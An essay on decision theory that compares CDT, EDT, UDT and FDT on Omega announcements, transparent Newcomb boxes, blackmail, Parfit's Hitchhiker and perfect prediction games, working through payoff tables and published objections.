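Commenters on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* argued at length about a harder case, in which Omega tells you that X will make the same move as you, and X is a piece of paper marked "Defect". If you cooperate, Omega's statement is false. One commenter warned that playing chicken with Omega in this way would not make the paper cooperate. It might only make you counterfactual, meaning that the branch in which you hear the announcement never happens.

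Someone who favoured cooperating saw no harm in that. They argued that you win by cooperating if X's move is correlated with yours, and that otherwise you lose nothing in reality.

Whether you lose anything depends on what X might be. In the earlier calculation for the two papers, Omega announces a match whenever it truthfully can, and you defect if you hear nothing. The table adds a twin to that calculation.

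| On hearing that the moves match, you would | X is your twin | X is a paper marked "Cooperate" | X is a paper marked "Defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 (Omega says nothing) |
| Defect | 1 | 5 (Omega says nothing) | 1 |

An agent who is willing to cooperate loses nothing if X is the paper marked "Defect", loses 2 if X is the paper marked "Cooperate", and gains 2 if X is a twin. Being willing to cooperate is therefore the better policy only if X is more likely to be a twin than a paper marked "Cooperate".

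A critic objected that winning depends on how your alternatives compare, and that by cooperating against the paper, you are "choosing nonexistence over a (D,D), which is not obviously a neutral choice". If the game goes ahead without the announcement, the choice is neutral according to the table, because you score 1 either way and only the conversation with Omega fails to exist. The critic would have a point if Omega cancelled the game, or did something worse, whenever it had nothing to announce. The problem doesn't rule this out.

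Participants then debated whether you can make yourself counterfactual. One thought that a particular instance of you has no influence over whether it is real. On this view, the real you will defect, as Omega has predicted, and a hypothetical you who cooperates loses nothing unless she cares about being identical to the real you. The participant thought it would be silly to care about that.

The hypothetical you and the real you run the same decision procedure and hear the same words, so if one cooperates, the other does too. This reply mistakenly assumes that they could act differently. If the real you is certain to defect on hearing the announcement, any cooperating version of you in the argument must run a different procedure.

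The critic answered that something must mark a situation as counterfactual. For example, its description might contain a contradiction, or the situation might not follow from an earlier state of the world that we take to be real. An agent's decision could mark it as counterfactual, since there is "nothing special about agents or their decisions".

We can imagine the story as a computer program that first calculates what your procedure returns for the input "X will make the same move as you", then compares the result with the paper. It runs the scene in which Omega speaks to you only if the two agree. If your procedure returns "cooperate", the program never reaches that scene. So the critic was right that a decision can settle whether a scene takes place. But the other participant was also right, in the sense that nobody in the scene makes herself disappear, because the program never ran it.

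That participant also pointed out that, whatever you choose, you can ask what would happen if you cooperated and what would happen if you defected. But if Omega is truthful and the paper is marked "Defect", only the question about defecting has an answer consistent with what you have heard.

One commenter in the thread accepted that you might not exist and recommended cooperating anyway. In this situation, the commenter argued, "you don't matter", and your job is to "not exist so the actual you can win". They also said that to know what nonexistence means here, you first have to work out where your choice is being calculated.

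Suppose the announcement takes place inside Omega's calculation of what it can truthfully say. The advice then makes sense, because the result affects what the actual you will hear. But you have nothing to gain against a paper that you know is marked "Defect". The actual you scores 1 whatever your policy, so the commenter's further claim that any agent who doesn't cooperate is "broken" goes too far.

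Suppose Omega really has spoken to you and you still feel determined to cooperate. Then you have made a mistake somewhere. You may be about to change your mind, X may not be that paper, or Omega may be less reliable than you thought. If Omega is wrong this time, cooperating gets you 0 instead of 1.

### When to cooperate after hearing "X will defect"

Defiance has a clearer advantage when you don't know whether X is a twin. Suppose X is your twin with probability *p* and is otherwise a paper marked "Defect". Omega tells you what X will do, and if X is your twin, it also tells X what you will do. If both statements would be stable, Omega says "cooperate" with probability *q*.

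| Your policy | X is your twin | X is the paper | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | You hear "X will cooperate" and get 3 | You hear "X will defect" and get 0 | 3*p* |
| Conform | You get 3 with probability *q*, otherwise 1 | You hear "X will defect" and get 1 | 1 + 2*pq* |
| Always defect | You hear "X will defect" and get 1 | You hear "X will defect" and get 1 | 1 |

(If you would do the opposite of whatever Omega says X will do, you hear nothing about a twin, and even if the two of you cooperated in silence, you would only equal the 3*p* of someone who always cooperates.)

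Always cooperating beats conforming when 3*p* is greater than 1 + 2*pq*, which means that

*p* > 1/(3 − 2*q*).

If Omega tosses a fair coin between stable statements, *q* is ½ and you should always cooperate if you are more likely than not to face a twin. With *p* = 0.6, always cooperating is worth 1.8 and conforming 1.6. If Omega always picks the bad news, *q* is 0 and you should always cooperate if *p* is above one third. If Omega always picks the good news, *q* is 1 and conforming is at least as good as always cooperating whatever *p* is, because conformists with twins also get 3.

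The gain comes entirely from twins who would otherwise hear "X will defect". If you conform, this happens in a fraction *p*(1 − *q*) of games, and you score 1 in each. If you refuse to conform, the statement becomes unstable, so Omega has to say "X will cooperate" instead, and you gain 2. The loss comes from the paper, where you score 0 instead of 1. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = ½, the average gain is 0.6 and the average loss is 0.4.

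Cooperating against the paper leaves you worse off because it doesn't make "X will defect" false, so Omega still makes the announcement. Planning to defy an announcement prevents it only if defying it would make it false.

Now imagine that you always cooperate and you have just heard "X will defect". If X were your twin, Omega would have said "X will cooperate", so you know that X is the paper. You get 0 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Under CDT and EDT you should defect, but an agent who follows UDT or FDT still cooperates, provided *p* was above the threshold before Omega spoke.

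### Agents who play chicken with their own proofs

The phrase "playing chicken with the universe" comes from work on agents that decide by searching for mathematical proofs. Such an agent is a program with access to its own source code and a description of its situation. For each possible act, it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take this act, I get this much", then takes the act with the highest proven payoff.

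The method can go wrong in a choice between $5 and $10. Suppose the agent finds a proof that it will get nothing if it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Since the agent doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and the proof contained no error. Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that such self-supporting proofs can exist. Researchers call a conditional proved this way a spurious counterfactual.

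In the comments to *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, a LessWrong post, one participant wanted to discuss an agent that takes 5 but imagines taking 10. Another preferred to picture two possible worlds, one in which the agent imagines and chooses 5 and one in which it imagines and chooses 10. An outside observer who doesn't know which kind of agent they are watching can picture both worlds, but this doesn't help the agent itself, because its source code allows only one of them.

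Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT has a similar problem. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If we reason the same way after supposing that FDT recommends an act it doesn't recommend, anything follows. For example, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

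Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that protects proof-based agents from the most direct form of this error. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks, for each of its possible acts, whether it can prove that it will not take that act. If it finds such a proof, it takes the act immediately.

If the agent's axioms are true, it will never find a proof that it won't take an act, because it would then take the act and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the agent never has to do anything reckless. But the rule still prevents it from first proving that it won't take the $10 and then concluding that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

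The protection is incomplete. If the axioms don't prove that the agent won't take the $10, they have a consistent interpretation in which it does. But in that interpretation, the agent may take the $10 only because a "proof" that it wouldn't has triggered the rule, which is an odd basis for working out what the $10 is worth.

An agent with this rule does whatever she can prove she won't do. This is harmless as long as everything she believes is true, but it becomes dangerous if she adds Omega's infallibility to her axioms. Suppose a stranger whom she takes for Omega tells her, "You will not drink the poison." She can now prove that she won't drink it, so the rule makes her drink it, and she dies. A real Omega could never have told her this, but a stranger who is wrong or lying could.

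### Taking a loss that you can see

The transparent boxes raise the same issue without a spoken announcement. In the version described earlier, only your response to seeing the million affects what Omega does, so FDT and UDT allow you to take the $1,000 if you find the large box empty. In Schwarz's version, a demon puts the million in the right-hand box if she predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if she predicts that you will take both.

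If the demon never errs, the contents must be stable in the same way as an announcement. An agent who would take only the right-hand box, whatever she saw in it, will always find it full. If she would take only that box when it is full but both boxes when it is empty, either prediction would come true, so she may get $1 million or $1,000. FDT and UDT therefore recommend taking only the right-hand box *even if it is empty*, a situation that an agent who follows this advice never faces.

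If the demon is fallible, someone committed to taking only the right-hand box will eventually have to leave $1,000 behind and take an empty box. If the demon misjudges one such person in a hundred, the policy is still worth $990,000 on average. Under CDT, however, the person who faces the empty box should take the $1,000, since the million isn't there.

Schwarz thinks that the unlucky person should do what CDT recommends, and gives an example with more vivid stakes. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for $1. He is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were a person who refuses. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since "Not being blackmailed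 isn't on the table."

Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on the size of the losses and on how often the blackmailer mistakenly approaches people who would refuse. Suppose that ruin is equivalent to losing $100,000 and that he approaches everyone who would pay. People who would pay then lose $1 each, and people who would refuse lose, on average, $100,000 times the fraction of them he approaches. Refusing is the better policy only if he approaches fewer than one in 100,000 of them. If he approaches one in 1,000, they lose $100 on average, and FDT recommends paying the dollar.

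The philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), removes most of this leeway. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. She left a note telling you she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else.

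The note is an announcement about your own move, and taking Left defies it. MacAskill holds that FDT recommends Left and that this is plainly wrong. Judged before you look, a policy of taking Left is better unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars, because it saves you $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. But you make the actual choice after you have looked and can see the bomb.

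### Replies to Schwarz and MacAskill

A commenter called artifax pointed out to Schwarz that if the predictors in these examples were infallible, nobody who defied them would suffer the loss. If the blackmailer always knows what you will do and approaches only people who will pay, then if he has approached you, you will pay, so the case in which FDT leaves you ruined is impossible. If he sometimes errs, artifax added, FDT still does better overall, because the cases in which it does worse are less likely than those in which it does better.

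Schwarz answered that he meant the fallible versions, so his cases are all possible. He agreed that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. He thought it fairer to ask which theory gets better results in a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, and by that test CDT usually wins. He admitted that he could not prove his test was the right one.

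The LessWrong user dxu offered a different defence, which another reader quoted to Schwarz. In dxu's view, the blackmail story doesn't specify whether "you" are real or hypothetical, and your decision determines which. You are almost certainly real if you pay, but if you refuse, you are very likely a counterfactual version of yourself in an extremely improbable world. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

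Read literally, dxu's point would matter even to a causal theorist. If the blackmailer predicts people by running conscious simulations of them, you might be a simulation, and your refusal would then cause the blackmailer to leave the real you alone. But she may not need to simulate anyone if she knows your character well. In that case, only the real you ever faces the choice, and dxu's reply amounts to the claim that you should choose the best policy, which Schwarz denies.

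A defender of FDT can argue by cases instead. If the predictor in MacAskill's example has foreseen your choice correctly and you take Left, there is no bomb in Left and you save $100. If she has foreseen it incorrectly, taking Left kills you. The first case is about a trillion trillion times more likely, so you should choose mainly with that case in mind.

MacAskill's supporters will say that the bomb is in plain view, so anyone who now takes Left is certainly in the case where the predictor was wrong. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed. Those who argue by cases hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the contents of the box vary with your choice. MacAskill's supporters hold the contents fixed, so the predictor is right if you take Right and wrong if you take Left. It is hard to argue for either approach without already assuming a decision theory.

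Schwarz's strangest case has no bomb. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist in misery than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, although you already exist. Artifax thought the story inconsistent, since your father must have reasoned about his own father, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children. Schwarz again had a fallible version in mind, in which your father's choice is only probably the same as yours, and he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better there. The case is awkward for anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind after seeing the million, because in both cases the agent gives something up for the sake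 of a fact she can see is already settled.

### Binding yourself in advance

Critics of the policy view accept part of it. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that, if you could commit yourself to taking one box before the demon made her prediction, you should. By committing he means turning your future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out the plan. The automaton makes no decision of its own, so its behaviour doesn't show what someone who is still free to choose ought to do.

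*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, from a commentary on Ahmed's book, gives exact terms for the difference. A plan is *rationally choosable* if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all the possible plans. It is *rationally implementable* if you could rationally do what it requires at each point where you have to choose. Dynamic Consistency is the principle that a plan has one of these properties if and only if it has the other.

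Always cooperating in the example with the twin and the paper tests this principle well. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = ½, this policy has the highest average score, so an agent who could bind herself and her twin before Omega spoke would choose it. But under CDT and EDT, she can't rationally carry it out once she has heard "X will defect". Under UDT, what she has heard should not change her choice, which preserves Dynamic Consistency.

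A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, tries to make such advice easier to accept. It suggests that the reason to stick to the policy is something like a reason to cooperate with your past self, and has nothing to do with decision theory. This explains why someone might honour a plan she really made. But UDT gives the same advice to a person who had never heard of Omega until it spoke, and the explanation is harder to apply to her because her past self made no plan to cooperate with.

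Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. A proud person who would sooner be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and her refusal is rational under CDT because giving in would be worse for her. Similarly, someone who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with the twin. But concern for others won't make her cooperate after hearing "X will defect" in the example above. If she is the sort of person who would cooperate, she can infer that X is a piece of paper, which has no interests for her to care about. To cooperate, she would have to value keeping to the policy for its own sake.

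## What would happen if the announcement were not made

If Omega cannot truthfully announce anything to you, you might play the game without an announcement, or something much worse might happen. Most versions of the problem do not specify which, although this can determine whether you should cooperate.

Suppose X is your twin with probability *p* and is otherwise a paper marked "Defect". Omega says "X will make the same move as you" whenever that will be true, and otherwise stays silent. The announcement is always true of a twin, but it is true of the paper only if you would respond by defecting. If you would respond by cooperating and X is the paper, Omega stays silent, and your score depends on what happens then.

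| On hearing "same move", you would | X is your twin | X is the paper | Average if you play on in silence | Average if silence leaves you with −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 3 | Omega says nothing | 1 + 2*p* | 13*p* − 10 |

If the game continues without an announcement, you can infer that X is the paper, so you defect and score 1. A cooperator then averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, which beats 1 whenever *p*, the chance of a twin, is above zero. If Omega instead cancels the game when it has nothing to announce and leaves you with a score of −10, the average becomes 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 10, and cooperating is better only if *p* is above 11/13, or about 85 per cent. With an even chance of a twin, a cooperator averages 2 in the first version and −3.5 in the second.

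CDT and EDT both take the announcement as given and ignore the branch in which Omega is silent. Once you have heard the announcement, CDT recommends defecting and EDT recommends cooperating. An agent who follows EDT would therefore cooperate even if silence would have left her with −10. UDT and FDT count the silent branch, so they give no recommendation until we specify its payoff.

The calculation also relies on an event that never happens. A cooperator who faces the paper doesn't hear the announcement, and the reason is what she *would* do if she heard it. But if Omega is infallible and truthful, she can't hear it. Several proposals try to make sense of supposing that she does.

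### Letting Omega make mistakes

The best-known case of this kind is Parfit's Hitchhiker, the problem of the traveller dying in the desert, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post by Chris_Leong, observes that LessWrong readers agree the traveller ought to pay, but that the problem is surprisingly hard to define when the driver is a perfect predictor. In the post's version, she loses 1,000,000 units of value if she is left in the desert and 50 if she pays in town.

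One remedy is to let the driver make occasional mistakes. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000. If he draws 1, he picks up the traveller whether or not she would pay. Otherwise, he predicts her perfectly. Even if he actually drew 120, we can imagine that he drew 1, in which case a traveller who never pays would be in town with a real choice. She loses 999,900 on average, while a traveller who pays loses 50.

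We can add the same kind of error to the silence example. With probability *e*, Omega says "same move" whether or not it will be true, and otherwise it is perfect. If you would defect, you still score 1. If you would cooperate and X is the paper, you score 0 when Omega errs and 1 when it stays silent and you play on. Your average is

3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*p* − *e*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than 1 when *p* is above *e*/(2 + *e*). If Omega errs once in 10,000 times, cooperating is better as long as the chance of a twin is above 1 in 20,001. As *e* shrinks, the threshold approaches zero, which is its value for a perfect Omega.

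A perfect Omega differs from the limit of a nearly perfect one when you know that X is the paper, so that *p* is 0. A cooperator then averages 1 − *e* and a defector averages 1. Defecting is better for every error rate above zero, but the two are equal when Omega is perfect. The difference is starker for an agent who follows EDT. If she has heard the announcement and cooperates, she expects 0 for any *e* above zero, because Omega must have made a mistake. Her expectation is also 0 in the limit, but it is undefined when *e* is exactly zero.

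Philosophers disagree about whether we should accept that answer for a perfect Omega. Nozick defended taking one box from an infallible predictor and both boxes from a fallible one. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* rejects that sort of distinction. Nobody could base such a distinction on a predictor's record, because a predictor who errs once in 10,000 predictions has about an even chance of getting nearly 7,000 in a row right.

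But an agent may treat perfect and imperfect predictors differently, as *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out, even when the imperfect one hardly ever errs. Suppose a traveller pays drivers she knows to be perfect and cheats all others. If the driver's error rate is *e*, she loses 1,000,000 × (1 − *e*) on average, which approaches 1,000,000 as *e* shrinks. If the driver is perfect, she loses only 50. Her policy may be foolish, but a perfect driver has to account for it, and he would predict her wrongly if he relied on how she treats fallible drivers.

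The result can also depend on the kind of error. Suppose Omega never speaks falsely but sometimes stays silent when it could have spoken. Against a known paper, if you play on when Omega is silent, you score 1 with either policy at every error rate, so the tie that false announcements broke in favour of defecting remains. An argument that lets the error shrink to zero should therefore specify the kind of error.

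### Predicting the response to an input

In the post's own solution, the driver is still perfect but predicts how the traveller would respond to the *information* that she is in town. Every real agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes.

The post begins with three descriptions of the world that leave the traveller's decision procedure unspecified: the desert at the start, the town after the driver has predicted payment, and the desert after he has predicted refusal. Each description comes with the sequence of observations that a traveller would make there, including the statement of the problem, which is treated as if she had learned it from an oracle. A fixed procedure converts the observations into a number that labels one of the three descriptions, and the traveller's decision procedure converts that number into an act.

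The labels allow a traveller who never pays to respond to "number 2", the town, even though no consistent description of the world puts her there. To find out what she would do, the driver runs her procedure on the observations that a paying traveller would make in town. If the result is "don't pay", he leaves her in the desert.

Omega can use the same method by treating "X will make the same move as you" as an input, like the program imagined earlier that compares your response with the paper.

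UDT, as Dai described it, already worked much like this. The post's sequel, *A Short Note on UDT*, calls a situation "conditionally consistent" if some agents could be in it and others could not. If an agent could be in the situation, her response to the input is what she would do there. If she could not, her response is the reason, because nobody puts an agent who responds that way in such a situation. The method covers only cases in which the agent's responses keep her out. If Omega spoke only to agents with a particular source code, for example, it would exclude all others whatever their responses.

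One difficulty is that different observations can lead to the same description of the world. The traveller might arrive in town by day or by night, which doesn't affect her payoff but could affect whether she pays. The post accepts that the problem must then include such details.

A commenter on the sequel objected to treating observations as a mere index for looking up an act. He thought this would discard the understanding of the world that observations give us and make it hard to discuss how much the situations matter morally. Chris_Leong replied that the index isn't arbitrary, because any agent who could be in town would interpret those observations as being in town.

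The same commenter came to agree that something was wrong with Parfit's Hitchhiker on this reading and that UDT couldn't handle it either. He guessed that people usually picture the desert and the town as separate scenes that can be set up independently. A traveller in town could then remember that the driver expected her not to pay and left her behind, and yet decide to pay. Chris_Leong answered that she could work out that her memory was impossible, and that she would need a logic that tolerates contradictions to go on reasoning. There are probably several such logics, and he suspected that any justification for choosing one would end up relying on inputs.

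I think this difficulty also affects the input method when the agent is good at reasoning. A simple program that always cooperates will respond to "same move" by cooperating. A more reflective agent may notice that she can't be hearing those words, and what she does next may depend on which of many contradictory conclusions she reaches first. The post answers that her model of the world could be mistaken, so she should be ready to act anyway. That is sensible advice, but not every agent will follow it.

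Agents that decide by searching for proofs risk the spurious counterfactuals described earlier, in which an agent proves that an act is worthless only because she won't perform it. Benson-Tilsen, in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies simple agents of this type that know the order in which they search. These agents can guarantee the best behaviour only by following the rule of doing whatever they can prove they won't do. An agent without this rule will still produce some response to an impossible input, and Omega can predict it, but the agent may have no good reason to choose that response.

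### Letting the prediction depend on the decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, generalise the idea behind the input method into a principle for setting up such problems. They consider a version of the transparent boxes in which the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The box here plays the role of the announcement, and the contrarian agent can make the predictor wrong every time by taking the large box alone if and only if it is empty.

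The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the problem by banning such policies. The ban keeps the predictor accurate, but leaves us unable to say what would happen to the agents it excludes. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor predict what the agent would do *if she saw that the large box was full*. More generally, they hold that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, which gives her response to each observation, rather than on what she ends up doing.

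Their graphs show why this works. In an ordinary causal graph, an arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses. If the prediction also depended on the act, a second arrow would run back, creating a loop. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a point for the mechanism behind each fact. For an act, that mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which has routes to both the prediction and the act. The prediction still influences the act, but nothing runs back from the act to the prediction, so there is no loop.

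Without the announcement, the prediction can't influence the choice it predicts, so any decision rule is compatible with any degree of accuracy. For example, a predictor could be right 99 per cent of the time about how an agent would respond to a full box, whichever rule the agent follows.

| Decision rule | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Take only the large box if it is full, both if it is empty | $990,010 |
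| Always take only the large box | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $11,000 |
| Take both if the large box is full, only the large box if it is empty | $10,010 |

The bottom row shows the contrarian, and the predictor can now be right about her. In 99 cases out of 100, it predicts that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves the large box empty and she takes the empty box. In the remaining case, she gets $1,001,000.

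MacDermott and colleagues point out that the trouble remains even if an evidential theorist talks only of correlations, and so avoids having causes run in a circle. If she claims only that 99 per cent of people who take one box find it full, and that 99 per cent of those who take both find that box empty, a contrarian makes her claim false too.

The principle works less well for spoken announcements. In the box case, the predictor only has to act on its prediction, whereas Omega has to make a stable announcement. The decision rule determines which announcements are stable, but not which of them Omega will choose, or what happens if none are stable.

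The principle doesn't settle how a twin's move depends on yours, either. A cooperator scores 3 against her twin in the silence example only if choosing her rule also determines her twin's rule. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two readings of choosing a different rule. It can mean changing how only your own copy of the program runs, which leaves the twin unaffected, or changing how every copy runs, which changes the twin too. An agent who chooses the best rule under the first reading will take one box when the boxes are transparent but still defect against her twin.

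### Hearing the words in a simulation

If Omega predicts your reaction by simulating you, the impossible event does happen inside the simulation. The cooperator who faces a paper hears "X will make the same move as you" there, where it need not be true. If you hear the announcement, you may be that simulated person, and your response may help determine what the real you hears.

As in the blackmail case, this reading matters even to a causal theorist, but you need to know how likely it is that you are the simulation. In *A Decision Problem*, Omega offers $1,000 either to you or to a simulation of you, and you can't tell which you are. If you are real, you get the $1,000 if you accept and nothing if you reject it. If you are the simulation, the real you gets $100 if you accept and a larger sum, say $10,000, if you reject the offer.

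Let *c* be the chance that you are the simulation. Rejecting is worth 10,000*c*, and accepting is worth 100*c* + 1,000(1 − *c*), so you should reject if *c* is above about 9 per cent. But in the puzzle, the probability is unknown. Omega might always choose the simulation, always choose the real you, or choose between them with any odds. You can't use the simulation reading to decide until you have some estimate of *c*.

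*Lucky Omega Problem*, another LessWrong post, applies the reading to an agent that hears that its opponent has the same code. A programmer submits a program to play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and receives whatever the program scores. Omega chooses the program's opponent, X, at random from an enormous but finite set of programs. The submitted program receives an honest "YES" or "NO" about whether X has the same source code. X receives "YES" whether or not the code is the same. The programmer has submitted a general-purpose agent that tries to get her the best result, and it receives "YES".

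For the player, "YES" amounts to an announcement that X will make the same move, since X has the same code and input, but for X it may be false. An agent who hears it therefore has to ask whether she is the player or X. According to the post, different approaches give different answers about what to do.

Under CDT, you should cooperate once you account for this uncertainty. According to the post, you are almost certainly X, because X always hears "YES" and a player hardly ever does. The odds may be less lopsided than that, since a player who hears "YES" has a copy who hears it too, but a 50% chance of being X is enough with the scores used in this report. Cooperating adds 3 or 4 to the programmer's score if you are X, depending on what the player does, and subtracts 1 or 2 if you are the player.

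FDT recommends the same choice. Your decision function determines what X does and may also determine what the player does, and making X cooperate is worth more than defecting as the player.

According to the post, UDT gives a different answer. It selects the program the programmer should have sent before Omega chose X, and the best one never cooperates. A comparison with a program that cooperates only on hearing "YES", again using this report's scores, shows why.

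| Program sent | X is the program that cooperates on "YES" | X is the program that never cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates on "YES" | 3 | 1 |
| Never cooperates | 5 | 1 |

If there are *N* programs and all are equally likely to be drawn, the second program, which never cooperates, scores 2/*N* more on average than the first. Sending a different program doesn't change which X Omega draws. If X is either of these two programs, the second scores at least as well as the first. If X is any other program, they score the same, because both defect on hearing "NO". Anyone who considers only the draws in which a program meets its own copy will prefer the first, because it scores 3 in that case and the second scores 1.

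The post's last approach is to consider what would happen if every program that shares your decision procedure cooperated on hearing "YES". Suppose there are *m* such programs, including yours. When X is one of the others, you hear "NO" and defect while X cooperates, so you score 5 instead of 1. When X is your exact copy, you score 3 instead of 1. The average gain is (4(*m* − 1) + 2)/*N*, so you should cooperate. The answer is again sensitive to which computations depend on yours.

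In an earlier version, *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, Omega runs a randomly chosen program to decide whether to put $1 million in a box, and the player learns whether that program is its own. One commenter considered only two programs, *b* and *c*, which make opposite choices when they learn that Omega ran their own code and otherwise take both boxes. If *b* takes one box when Omega runs *b*, then *c* takes both when Omega runs *c*. *b* therefore gets $1 million when Omega runs *b* and $1,000 when Omega runs *c*, an average of $500,500. If *b* instead takes both boxes when Omega runs *b*, then *c* takes one when Omega runs *c*. *b* then gets $1,000 when Omega runs *b* and $1,001,000 when Omega runs *c*, an average of $501,000. Making *b* more cooperative makes *c* less so, and the commenter concluded that *b* should take both boxes.

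A critic of both posts thought there was less of a mystery than they suggested. If you assume that Omega has drawn your own program, it has in effect predicted you perfectly, but if you don't, its choice has nothing to do with you. The critic thought these were different problems with different answers, and that it was "totally up for grabs" which one the agent should solve. He preferred to take the "YES" as given and cooperate. Another reader thought UDT's answer was right and found nothing strange about it.

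The critic seems right that each answer follows from its own assumptions. But the agent who has heard "YES" still faces the question that divided people over the bomb and the blackmailer, and the possibility of being a simulation doesn't remove it. That possibility doesn't arise if Omega can foresee the agent's choice without a simulation. And a simulation that merely reproduces the agent's choices need not care what happens to the real agent.

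### Problems that have no answer yet

All these proposals assume that the original problem has an answer and that we only need a better way of finding it. Some people doubt this. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) starts by observing that if a perfect predictor has filled the transparent box and you can see the million, you will take only that box. Strictly speaking, there is nothing left to ask about what you should do, because taking only that box is "the only action consistent with the problem statement".

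To get a real question, he suggests erasing your knowledge that the box is full and anything that tells you what you will decide. Two kinds of agent are then possible, and those who take only the large box end up richer than those who take both. He concludes that "you don't have a decision theory problem" if nothing you could erase would leave more than one consistent possibility.

Erasing information changes the question from what is best for the agent who sees the million to what is best for whoever reaches the end of the scenario. Chris_Leong acknowledges that this widens the range of agents we care about, and he finds the change natural. A causal theorist would say that it replaces the agent's problem with a different agent's problem.

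*Is Omega Impossible?* raises a related worry. It compares such puzzles to a story in which an infallible and truthful Omega tells you that 2 + 2 = 5. Those assumptions let you prove anything, so any conclusion about what to do is worthless. The objection is fair when Omega tells a committed cooperator that her move will match a paper marked "Defect". It doesn't apply to the silence example, which contains no contradiction. In that example, Omega speaks in some cases and not in others, and we aren't told what happens when it stays silent.

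For an agent who chooses policies, that missing information can include how often Omega speaks about twins and about papers, as well as her score in the silent branch. Suppose again that silence leaves her with −10, but that Omega doesn't always speak when it truthfully can. If it speaks equally often about twins and papers, the threshold stays at 11/13, because the gains and losses from cooperating shrink by the same proportion. If it speaks half as often about papers as about twins, the loss from cooperating is halved relative to the gain. Cooperating is then better when 2*p* is greater than 5.5(1 − *p*), so the threshold falls to 11/15, or about 73 per cent. With a 75 per cent chance of a twin, she should therefore defect in the first case and cooperate in the second, although she hears the same sentence in both.

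## Games in which every move is foreseen and known

So far Omega has told an agent about a single move or a single match. Some game theorists have studied games in which every player knows the whole course of play in advance. These games need no announcement, because each player deduces the outcome and knows that the others have too.

These games are based on perfect prediction, an idea from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, explains it with an agent called Mary. She picks a strategy S, and the other players have anticipated S. If she had picked T instead, they would have anticipated T. Standard game theory assumes that they would still have anticipated S and would have been wrong.

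Under either assumption, it can be true that nobody ever makes a mistake, but the assumptions differ about moves that nobody makes. "A predictor that never errs" may mean only that all its actual predictions are true, or it may also mean that its predictions would have been true whatever you had done. Dupuy's players are predictors in the stronger sense.

### The baker and the customer

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) works out what such players would do when they move in turn and can see all earlier moves. In one example, which Fourny elsewhere describes as a visit to a baker, Peter can give Mary a loaf or keep it. If he gives it to her, she can pay or leave without paying.

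| Peter | Mary | Peter's score | Mary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loaf | (no choice) | 0 | 0 |
| Hands it over | Walks off | −1 | 2 |
| Hands it over | Pays | 1 | 1 |

Backward induction, the standard method, starts with the last choice and works back to the first. Once Mary has the loaf, she scores 2 by walking off and 1 by paying, so she walks off. Peter foresees this and keeps the loaf. Each scores 0, although both would have preferred a sale.

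Fourny and colleagues start with the first choice instead and discard every outcome that the players could not foresee and still bring about. They use two principles:

1. Discard an outcome if the player whose turn it is has an option that is sure to give her more, counting only the outcomes that are still left.
2. If everything left after one option is better for her than everything left after the others, she takes that option. Discard the rest.

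Suppose everyone foresees that Peter will hand over the loaf and Mary will walk off. Peter would score −1, but he can be sure of 0 by keeping the loaf, so he keeps it and the foreseen outcome doesn't happen. The first principle therefore discards that outcome. If Peter hands over the loaf, the only outcome left is that Mary pays, which gives him 1. This is better than 0, so by the second principle he hands it over, and Mary pays.

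A *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* is a path through the game to an outcome that survives this procedure. The players foresee the outcome, have no interest in changing their choices, and play towards it. This is the condition for a stable announcement, applied to all the players at once.

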